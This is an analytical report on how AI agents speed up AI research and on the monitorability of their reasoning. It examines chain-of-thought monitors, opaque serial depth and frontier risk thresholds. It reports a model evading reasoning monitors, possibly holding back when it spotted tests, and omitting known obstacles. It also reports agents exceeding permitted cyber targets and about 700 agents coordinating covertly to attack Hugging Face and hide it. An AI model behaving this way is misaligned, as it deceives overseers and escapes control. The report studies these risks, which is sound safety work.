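OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. The effect of a recent safety restriction gives some idea of how short computing power already is. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted where the model could run. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85%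 of that drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though these may have been less useful than the ones they replaced. When experiments are already waiting for processors, agents that write experiments faster mostly add to the backlog.

### Estimates of the actual speed-up

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with the agents produces as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Doubling a team usually less than doubles its output, so the agents would usually raise the whole team's output by less than that. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not match what staff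 would actually give up.

METR's estimate for Anthropic, described earlier, is close to the figure from OpenAI's survey. Infobae puts the faster rate of improvement at 1.9 times the old one. If AI accounts for four fifths of the extra 0.9, as METR believes, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the survey figure describes how researchers value a tool and METR's describes how quickly models improve.

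Anthropic's index alone can't explain an effect of that size. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.4 times as fast. But people also use Claude for much of the remaining 74%, under closer direction. If that work went a third faster, and the 26% went ten times as fast, research would go 1.7 times as fast overall. So most of the benefit could come from modest help with work that people still lead.

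Measures of the finished models have moved much less than measures of agents' activity. OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference would be an acceleration of 17%, but even that is doubtful, because the two versions use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models do better on OpenAI's. Ramez Naam's estimates of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete reliably, described earlier, also rose more slowly than the benchmark forecasts implied. But nobody knows how much research a point takes, and if each point takes more than the last, even a steady rise requires research to speed up.

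A measure OpenAI published in November suggests the opposite. Researchers run the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one eighth, the log-perplexity would be ln 8, or about 2.1.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reads the company's chart as showing that its models barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. They then improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and further with an unreleased model. The timing fits the spread of agents inside OpenAI very well, but it also fits a rise in computing power, or a decision to put more effort into pre-training after years in which most progress came from later training. The philosopher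 Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

Together, these figures make a gain of somewhat less than a factor of two plausible for the leading companies, but they don't support a factor of ten.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

A gain of 1.7 could be the start of a runaway process or a single improvement that soon levels off. Better models speed up research, which produces better models, but each improvement usually takes more work than the one before.

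Suppose progress comes in equal steps. Each step makes research *a* times as fast and the next step *d* times as much work. The time per step then changes by a factor of *d*/*a*, so steps get shorter only if *a* is greater than *d*. If the first step takes 12 months and each step takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the times are:

| Speed gained per step (*a*) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
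|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no help from AI) | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| 1.3 | 12 months | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.8 | 12 months | 10 | 8 | 7 |

In the second row, AI more than halves the time the fourth step would have taken, yet progress still slows down. So evidence that agents speed up research is not enough to conclude that the acceleration will reinforce itself. In the last row, an unlimited number of steps would fit into 72 months. In practice, something the formula leaves out, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, would limit progress long before that.

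Spending has also been growing, which makes it hard to isolate the models' contribution. A company that doubles its computing power every year can keep its steps equally short even if its models contribute little. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to know *a* for the models alone. The disagreement over how much of the recent acceleration came from spending is largely about that number.

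Whether agents do research or only the engineering within it affects the answer, because if people keep doing a fixed share of the work, *a* shrinks as agents get faster. Suppose agents do 80% of the work. Doubling their speed from 10 to 20 times a person's makes the whole laboratory 1.17 times as fast. The next doubling speeds it up by a further factor of 1.09, and the one after that by 1.05. Unless progress stops getting harder, *a* soon falls below *d*, however fast the agents become.

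If agents work ten times as fast as people, the laboratory would have to raise the agents' share of the work from 80% to 90%, and then to 97%, to keep speeding up by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The remaining 20% probably includes choosing questions, judging ambiguous results and deciding whether to start again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that forecasts of explosive progress, including those of Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025 and Cunningham and colleagues in 2026, depend on AI systems doing AI research themselves. If agents remain as poor at those decisions as they were in the shadow evaluations, they can give their developers only a large one-time gain in speed.

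People could also reorganise the work so that it needs fewer such decisions. A laboratory that can score its ideas easily relies less on good taste, because it can try more of them. This is probably the most promising route for present agents, and it would favour research that is easy to score.

### Whether agents could find their own replacement

The architecture of a language model is a few hundred lines of code, and agents already edit such code. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes the training program of a small transformer, runs it briefly and keeps the changes that lower the error. The setup also allows the agent to replace the transformer with a different architecture.

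But small tests can favour the wrong design. Suppose a transformer's reducible error, the part that more training can remove, is *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the computing power used, measured in units of one small test. A new design has a reducible error of 1.2 × *C*<sup>−0.07</sup>, which starts higher but falls faster. It is 20% higher in the small test, so a search that keeps only the best-scoring designs would discard the new one. The new design would overtake the transformer only at about 9,100 times the computing power of the test. At a million times, its reducible error would be 9% lower than the transformer's.

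An agent could discover this by training each design at three sizes. At 1, 10 and 100 units, the new design would be 20%, 15% and 9% worse, and an attentive researcher would notice the gap closing. The three runs take 111 times as much compute as the small test alone, so the agent couldn't do this for every candidate and would have to choose a few losing designs worth testing further. The agents that worked on the unpublished papers instead dropped their most ambitious ideas in the first ten hours. Ding and colleagues mention a similar result from Lim and colleagues, whose agents got better at carrying out experiments but didn't revise their overall strategy.

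People could make that choice and leave everything else to agents, as OpenAI's pre-training researchers now seem to do. They could also ensure patience by adding a rule to the harness that every new kind of design gets the full series of tests. Either way, a new architecture could emerge without any agent having the judgement to recognise it at the start.

The architecture that emerges will then depend on the tests. The benefit of a model that loops through its layers before producing each token would show up in a series like this one. Learning during use is much harder to score, so agents guided by present scores are more likely to find a better way to reason between tokens than a better way to learn from experience.

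## Whether the reasoning of future systems can still be read

A better way to reason between tokens would also make a system harder to supervise, because people can read the tokens but not the calculations between them. To find out why a current agent changed `train.py`, a person can read its chain of thought, its tool calls and the files it wrote.

An agent's tool calls and its chain of thought can reveal different things. Suppose the agent reports the accuracy of a single lucky run. Its tool calls show that it ran the new training script only once, but not why. Its chain of thought might show whether it forgot that results vary between runs or knew and hoped nobody would check.

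### Why a long plan leaves a written record

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about forty other researchers published a position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among their employers. They called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They wanted developers to measure it, publish the results, and consider them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

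*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues mainly that a transformer's top layer can pass information to the bottom one only through the tokens it writes, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform has to pass through text. The paper quotes a short version of this argument: "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

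The argument holds only under three conditions. The model must have no other route from its late layers back to its early ones. The task must need many steps in sequence, since a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel without writing anything. The words must mean what they appear to mean. Pre-training on human writing encourages this, but reinforcement learning rewards reasoning for being useful, whether or not anyone can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pre-training still has the stronger influence, but warn that this could change if developers greatly expand reasoning training.

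Even then, the argument covers only the reasoning a model has to write down. Models also write down a lot of reasoning they could do silently, and they may stop writing it down as they improve.

### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations that a system can carry out without passing through something people can read. A model with 100 layers has a depth of roughly 100, because it writes a token after each pass through the layers. If it takes 1,000 latent steps through the same layers before writing a token, its depth is roughly 100,000.

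A model that wrote 1,000 tokens in a code nobody can decipher would also have a depth of 100,000. The measure therefore depends on a judgement about what people can read as well as on the model's architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering what the text was rewarded for during training.

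Counting layers is imprecise because a layer can be simple or complicated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. A multiplication, an addition or a simple function of one number counts as 1. A sum of *n* numbers counts as log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, because a computer can add them in pairs at the same time. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

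- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which makes 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. A shallower way to compute the same result may exist, and finding the shallowest is usually infeasible, so the method gives an upper bound. For the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens. At 131,072 tokens this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of the text would add only 20.

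Other designs behave very differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the number of values in a hidden state.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | Roughly the number of latent steps times the depth of one pass |
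| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

The last row applies to more than latent reasoning. If a system stores what it learns in its weights, or in a learned memory that outlasts the session, a decision can depend on months of earlier computation that nobody read, even if each pass is as shallow as in current systems. Notes in files avoid this problem as long as people can understand them, which is a safety argument for using them even though they are clumsier.

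Reasoning can remain readable when a model's design changes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines its text over several rounds, and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought. But the paper warns that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make such a model much more opaque without any change to its architecture.

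### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed measurements so far are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored Astra by answering questions about what it had done. In some tests, OpenAI planted a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken or determine whether Astra had cheated to get a better score.

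The score is the product of two rates. If a monitor catches 80% of the cases it should flag and correctly clears 90% of the rest, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the cases it should.

OpenAI first ran the tests without encouraging the models to hide anything, and compared Astra with Sol:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with Sol |
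|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows in longer reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher, though partly because of flaws in the tests |
| Everything | Generally lower |

Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mostly because there was less of it. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the difference disappeared. Length helps explain the decline, but a monitor can only use what the model writes, and at medium reasoning effort Astra scored lower in almost every test.

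In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion, even when the chain was longer.

OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions to control their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed these instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control could in principle leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

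The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. It gave models competition mathematics problems to answer in a single pass and measured a time horizon much as METR does. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the figure is even roughly right, a monitor will never see the reasoning behind many tasks that would take a person several minutes.

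Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to, mainly against monitors that saw only its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming in a test. But Astra couldn't hide reasoning that it needed to write out. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a coding task. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics found the work every time.

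OpenAI takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, objects that a task can require written reasoning without requiring the incriminating part to be written. For example, an agent could work out a change to `train.py` openly but never write down its decision to report only the lucky run. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the forbidden work in that test was the part that needed written reasoning.

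thezvi quotes OpenAI's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Both releases made written reasoning less useful to a monitor, but two releases less than three months apart are limited evidence of a trend.

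### The dispute over how OpenAI built Astra

Two days before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* offered an apparent explanation for the decline. Citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, it said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which loops layers before each token. According to the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the report said the effect on Astra wasn't necessarily significant, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what developers might do with the technique later.

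Jakub Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but attributed this to factors other than the architecture.

A factor of two is small compared with the factor of 1,000 in the latent-reasoning example. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them six times instead of once. Its depth rises from 100 to 80 + 20 × 6 = 200, about the same as if it had another 100 layers. Running the same 20 layers 500 times would give a depth of 10,080. Critics mainly fear the move from a few loops to hundreds, because a developer that has learned to train a looped model can increase the number of loops.

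Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the report "very bad if true", but welcomed the news that the increase in depth was minor. Kahn (2026) found in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that several experts worried more about the precedent Astra would set for other companies than about Astra itself.

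The claims in this dispute have different levels of support. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Pachocki has said publicly that the depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't check the claim or turn it into a number. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that it used some. How many layers repeat, and how often, is unknown. TNW also mentions reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company deliberately reduced visibility to improve performance.

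The cause of the decline is also unsettled. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That control grew during reinforcement learning, as it had not in earlier models, and across several generations it has risen along with the ability to work without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to come from greater capability alone. The trend led its author to expect a single-pass horizon of five to nine minutes, not 31. The author suspects that something else in training contributed, such as accidental pressure on the chain of thought or training data about how laboratories monitor it.

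Neither side has published the most useful comparison, which would be between two models trained the same way except that only one has loops. According to the commentary, OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying one, because developers can remove loops but won't stop making their models more capable.

### Whether written reasoning was ever reliable

Sceptics can argue that developers could never really read a model's reasoning in the first place. A chain of thought is text that a model has learned to produce, and it may leave out what decided the answer, as it did with the patients' opinions. The older studies of coding agents that Rombaut reviewed also found steps in which an agent's action didn't match its written reasoning. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed and more often unclear than that of earlier models. Many outsiders can see only a summary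 of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long cyber tests.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can be useful even if it misses some misbehaviour. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs involve misbehaviour, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. If it catches 90% of the misbehaviour, a flagged run has a 91% chance of being bad and an unflagged run has a 1.1% chance. If it catches only 30%, those chances become 77% and 7.3%. A flag is still strong evidence of misbehaviour, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Investigators who already know that something went wrong can therefore still learn from the chain of thought after it has stopped being good evidence that a model is safe.

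In one such case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate, said that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and that reasoning in latent space would have greatly undermined their work.

Written reasoning can also help show whether an agent exceeded its limits by mistake or by choice. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber tasks in a simulated network. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to lead it outside the permitted targets, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and still often went beyond them. Its actions alone could have looked like a misunderstanding of the instructions. The reasoning was also AISI's only evidence that Astra often considered whether the network was simulated. Astra might therefore have behaved differently in a real one.

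### Ways to keep a system readable

One remedy is to read the internal states. Researchers can record a model's hidden states while it is cheating and while it isn't, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. They can also take a state from the middle of a calculation and convert it into words as though it came from the last layer, a technique called the logit lens. If such methods worked on latent reasoning, they would reduce its opaque depth. In a model with 100 layers that takes 1,000 latent steps, reliably reading every tenth step would cut the depth from 100,000 to 1,000.

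OpenAI is investigating monitors based on internal states but says it is unsure whether its efforts will be enough. A classifier trained on internal states detects only what its makers trained it to detect, whereas someone reading text may notice a problem nobody thought of. Researchers can check a classifier against written reasoning while that reasoning is still useful, so they have a reason to develop these methods before it becomes even less informative.

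Developers can also keep graders from seeing the chain of thought during training. Suppose honest attempts to speed up `train.py` succeed 40% of the time, while attempts that rely on a lucky run always pass the evaluator. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives zero to any attempt that mentions relying on luck, the average scores are 0.4 for honest attempts, 0 for attempts that mention luck and 1 for attempts that rely on it without mentioning it. Training then favours the last kind. If the grader sees only the result, the model still learns to rely on luck, but training doesn't penalise reasoning that mentions it, so the developer can find the problem and fix the evaluator.

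This precaution wasn't enough for Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, yet Astra became much better at controlling it. Pachocki suggests that the pressure was indirect. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents, many of which need supervision, so it is getting harder for developers to tell which text to leave ungraded. A research system made of many agents would have this problem throughout, since one agent's report is part of another's reasoning.

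The third remedy is an agreement not to build opaque systems. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wants the leading laboratories to promise never to train a large model that people can't monitor. But they would have a strong incentive to break that promise. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so a company that refused to use them might spend two to ten times as much on computing for the same performance. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy.

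Companies also have an incentive to keep reasoning readable, because they need to know what their own agents are doing. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by confidence in monitoring. Low confidence would restrain a cautious developer, but a less cautious one might notice the problem only after an accident.

An agreement would need terms that outsiders can check. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes that companies disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning and communication, and offers a version of its depth measure for the purpose. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already have to send the AI Office a report on each model's evaluations, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Those samples would reveal little about a model that reasoned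 internally.

If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit on depth would not be enough, because Astra became much harder to monitor even though its depth stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Companies would also have to agree on how much misbehaviour a monitor must be able to catch. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is. A strict limit on depth would also prohibit any lasting memory that people can't read, which would rule out most current proposals for models that learn on the job.

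## What a change of architecture does to a risk assessment

A system that learned on the job would change from month to month, but a published risk assessment describes one model at one time. For example, the assessment OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026 covers the model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a publicly released model.

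### How OpenAI reached the rating

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps the company produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. In the framework's example, a step like the one from o1 to o3 would have to take about four weeks. OpenAI must tighten its security when a model reaches High. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

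OpenAI gave the model five tests, which thezvi lists:

- **Internal Research Debugging.** The model reads code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and identifies the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P.** It writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output.
- **NanoGPT.** It reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
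- **PostTrainBench Lite.** It improves an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- **MLE-Bench Revised.** It trains a model on competition data, and OpenAI scores the predictions on examples the model hasn't seen.

In all five tests, someone else has chosen the problem and knows how to recognise a good answer. The tests therefore suit the High threshold, which is about having a good engineer, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model could be a research scientist.

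OpenAI also surveyed 28 researchers, and 27 preferred the model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. This is close to the framework's definition of High. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the true share could be as low as 82%. A more serious problem is that the choice was hypothetical, and nobody had to give up an engineer. An engineer also learns the project over the following months, which researchers may not count when they imagine choosing for the next week. thezvi thinks the five tests are too few to give a good picture on their own, but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

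The assessment describes two main routes to harm. In the first, the model corrupts research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering evaluation results, generating unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. This might look like ordinary work, and the damage might appear only in a later model. In the second, agents obtain credentials or a model's weights and then operate without authorisation.

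24-ore's *Testet e pavarura* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, which were designed to reveal misleading omissions, GPT-6.2 Astra left out known obstacles in 22.28% of cases, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. An omission is not sabotage, but a researcher who never hears that 16-bit arithmetic made a test fail can make the same bad decision whether the agent hid the failure or just didn't mention it.

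Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI checked its behaviour, isolated research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). thezvi credits OpenAI for these steps but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

### Thresholds at other companies

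Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also contain thresholds for AI research. The companies revise these documents often, and the table uses versions from 2025.

| Company | Thresholds for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: like a capable mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
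| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher threshold: two average years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate. Separate threshold: the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

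A model can be a very useful assistant without being able to replace anyone, so GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating doesn't imply that it would reach Anthropic's threshold for an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds require progress to speed up by a factor of about two, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a factor of five. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as in 2024 and 2025, which is close to the lower figure. But Anthropic's threshold uses an earlier period for comparison and measures growth in computing power adjusted for better methods, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

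A threshold based on the speed of progress applies to any architecture. If a new kind of model doubled the speed of research, the company would notice without knowing how the model stored its memory, but only after the acceleration had happened. Tests such as NanoGPT can give an earlier warning if the tested system resembles the one that later does the research.

### What the assessment assumes

An assessment like OpenAI's depends on five assumptions:

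- The tested system is the one that people will use.
- Its weights stay fixed.
- One agent is the right unit to test.
- People and monitors can read its reasoning.
- Change is slow enough to test again in time.

Some of these hold only roughly even for current agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked on a version of the NanoGPT task. Each run used eight graphics processors for up to eight days, or up to 64 processor-days. Prime Intellect contrasts this with a test in which OpenAI used one processor for less than a day, and another in which Anthropic had a model work on an ordinary computer processor. A company's own research agents have far more time and hardware than those two tests provided, so short tests may miss abilities that appear only in long runs.

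The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model detected the evaluation and held back. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills. Either explanation would make it hard to infer a model's limits from one set of tests.

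Retesting has to be frequent. None of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reached High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level just over four months later, with fixed weights and probably without a radically new design.

### When the harness improves

Suppose assessors conclude that an agent couldn't break into a hospital's computers because it always lost track of what it had learned about the network. Its developer later gives it a searchable record of its earlier attempts. This removes the reason for the assessors' conclusion, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

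The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a better harness can undermine a claim that an agent can't do a task. After a small update, assessors should repeat the tests in which the agent came close to a threshold, or failed because it ran out of context, lacked a tool or stopped too soon, but they needn't repeat the others.

A new harness can also change an agent's propensity to do harm, not just its ability, from what testers saw. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks like these are better evidence than invented ones, but old tasks can't show how an agent will use powers that a new harness gives it, such as starting jobs overnight or spending money.

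Risk could also fall, because the harness enforces permissions. An agent that can read the hospital's records but has no way to send them anywhere is safer than one with the same model and an open network connection. A better harness might keep more complete logs for investigators.

### When the system searches

A search system that makes hundreds of attempts can do things that a single agent almost never does. Infobae reports that in cyber tests by the firm Irregular, the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Suppose the model had a 1% chance of solving each one on a single attempt, and the testers made five attempts at each. The chance of 75 failures in a row would be 0.99<sup>75</sup>, or 47%, so it would be unsurprising if every attempt failed. A system that made 500 attempts at one of those challenges would have a 99.3% chance of solving it, provided the attempts were independent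 and the challenge allowed that many.

Many attackers would have a good evaluator, since it is usually obvious whether a break-in has worked. Designing a new pathogen through repeated trials is harder because each real test takes time, materials and a laboratory. So an assessor has to consider how easily someone can check whether an attempt at the harmful task has succeeded, which single-attempt tests don't measure.

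For AI research, *Frontis-MA1* measured how much a search system can add. On NatureBench Lite, a set of research tasks, switching to the search system while keeping the model fixed raised the share of tasks on which the agent matched the best published result from 20% to 50%. Training the model further, with the search system fixed, then raised it to 70%. The model had 35 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards. A developer that tested only the bare model and set its safeguards accordingly would have missed more than half of the gain.

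Assessors should therefore include the number of attempts and the quality of the evaluator in the test. If the deployed system will make 1,000 attempts, they can estimate its success rate from fewer, but only if they have seen some successes. If they see none in 75 attempts, they can't tell whether the chance of success per attempt is 1% or 0.01%. Over 1,000 attempts, a 1% chance makes at least one success almost certain, while a 0.01% chance makes it only about 10% likely.

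Search also has a safety advantage, because a system like AlphaEvolve doesn't need an agent with months of memory, and people can examine the winning program before anyone uses it. The danger shifts towards programs that exploit a fault in the evaluator, and such exploits may be harder to notice than an agent misbehaving openly.

### When the system learns from its work

An agent's memories can change its behaviour even while the model's weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a coding agent memories drawn from its own work on ordinary software repairs, then asking it to write harmful programs. The memories reduced its refusal rate from about 99% to about 54%.

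The memories were records of completed coding tasks and contained no harmful requests. Perhaps they made the agent treat the next request as another coding task to finish. Telling the agent to use its memories only as references recovered part of the loss. In a different test, a customer service agent whose records linked refunds with high ratings began to offer refunds that customers hadn't asked for. The experiments used older models and particular kinds of memory, so the percentages won't transfer to GPT-6.2 Astra. But the experiments are direct evidence that a new agent's safety test results can become wrong after months of use.

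These agents kept their memories as text, so a person could have found and deleted the harmful ones. If a system instead learns continually by updating its weights, there may be no single memory to delete. What it learns could also weaken the good behaviour it was trained to have. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI in September withheld the model, which had been more deceptive than earlier models in tests, but planned to keep the same base model and correct its behaviour with reinforcement learning. If further training can correct a model's behaviour, learning from everyday work might undo the correction.

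A change of architecture most weakens the argument that a system would not try to do harm. That argument relies on observing how the system behaves, and a system that keeps learning won't keep behaving the same way. The argument that a system is unable to do harm also gets weaker, since the system may acquire a skill it lacked when it was tested.

The number of systems to test would also grow. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy that learns from their own work, and one copy in 200 develops a dangerous habit. If an assessor examines 50 copies chosen at random, there is a 78% chance that none has the habit. To be 95% confident that fewer than one copy in 1,000 has it, an assessor would need to examine about 3,000 copies from a much larger population and find the habit in none of them. Each copy would also need months of real experience before its test.

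A developer could reduce this problem by letting the system learn facts about a customer's project while preventing changes to the parts of the model that most affect its conduct, if researchers can find out which parts those are. The developer could also save a version every night, rerun a short set of safety tests and go back to the old version if the results got worse. Continual learning might even lower the risk in some cases, because a system corrected once would not repeat the mistake the next day, provided that corrections last at least as well as bad habits.

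### When the reasoning can't be read

Safeguards weaken most when an agent's reasoning moves out of text. Suppose an agent's misbehaviour has to get past three checks. A monitor that reads the reasoning misses 20% of cases, a monitor that watches actions misses 30%, and a human reviewer misses half of what remains. If their mistakes are independent, 3% of cases (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) get past all three. If the reasoning is no longer in text, the first monitor can't read it, and 15% get through.

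The real increase could be larger than calculated, because a human reviewer who relies on the written reasoning would also become less effective. It could be smaller if both monitors usually catch the same obvious cases, since losing one would then matter less.

There would also be less evidence that a system would not try to misbehave, because assessors would see good behaviour in a test but not the reasons for it. They would need to retest the monitors on misbehaviour they had planted, and do so again whenever the developer increased the number of latent steps.

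This change of architecture seems unlikely to lower the risk by itself. Better ways to read internal states would reduce the risk, but they would help with ordinary models too.

### When many agents work together

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the clearest case of assessing the wrong unit. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. METR's investigation found they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide what they had done.

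Suppose tests had shown that a single agent starts an unauthorised attack once in 10,000 runs. If 1,200 agents acted independently, the chance of at least one attack would be about 11%, and the expected number of attackers would be 0.12. An assessor could reasonably call that a small risk of a small incident. The calculation does not account for one agent's discovery reaching hundreds of others, which can then divide up the work.

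Communication may not explain all 700. Many of the agents might have reached the same bad idea separately, because they had the same kind of task and similar training. Even then, a risk assessment would have little reason to treat the agents as independent, because copies of a model can share a weakness.

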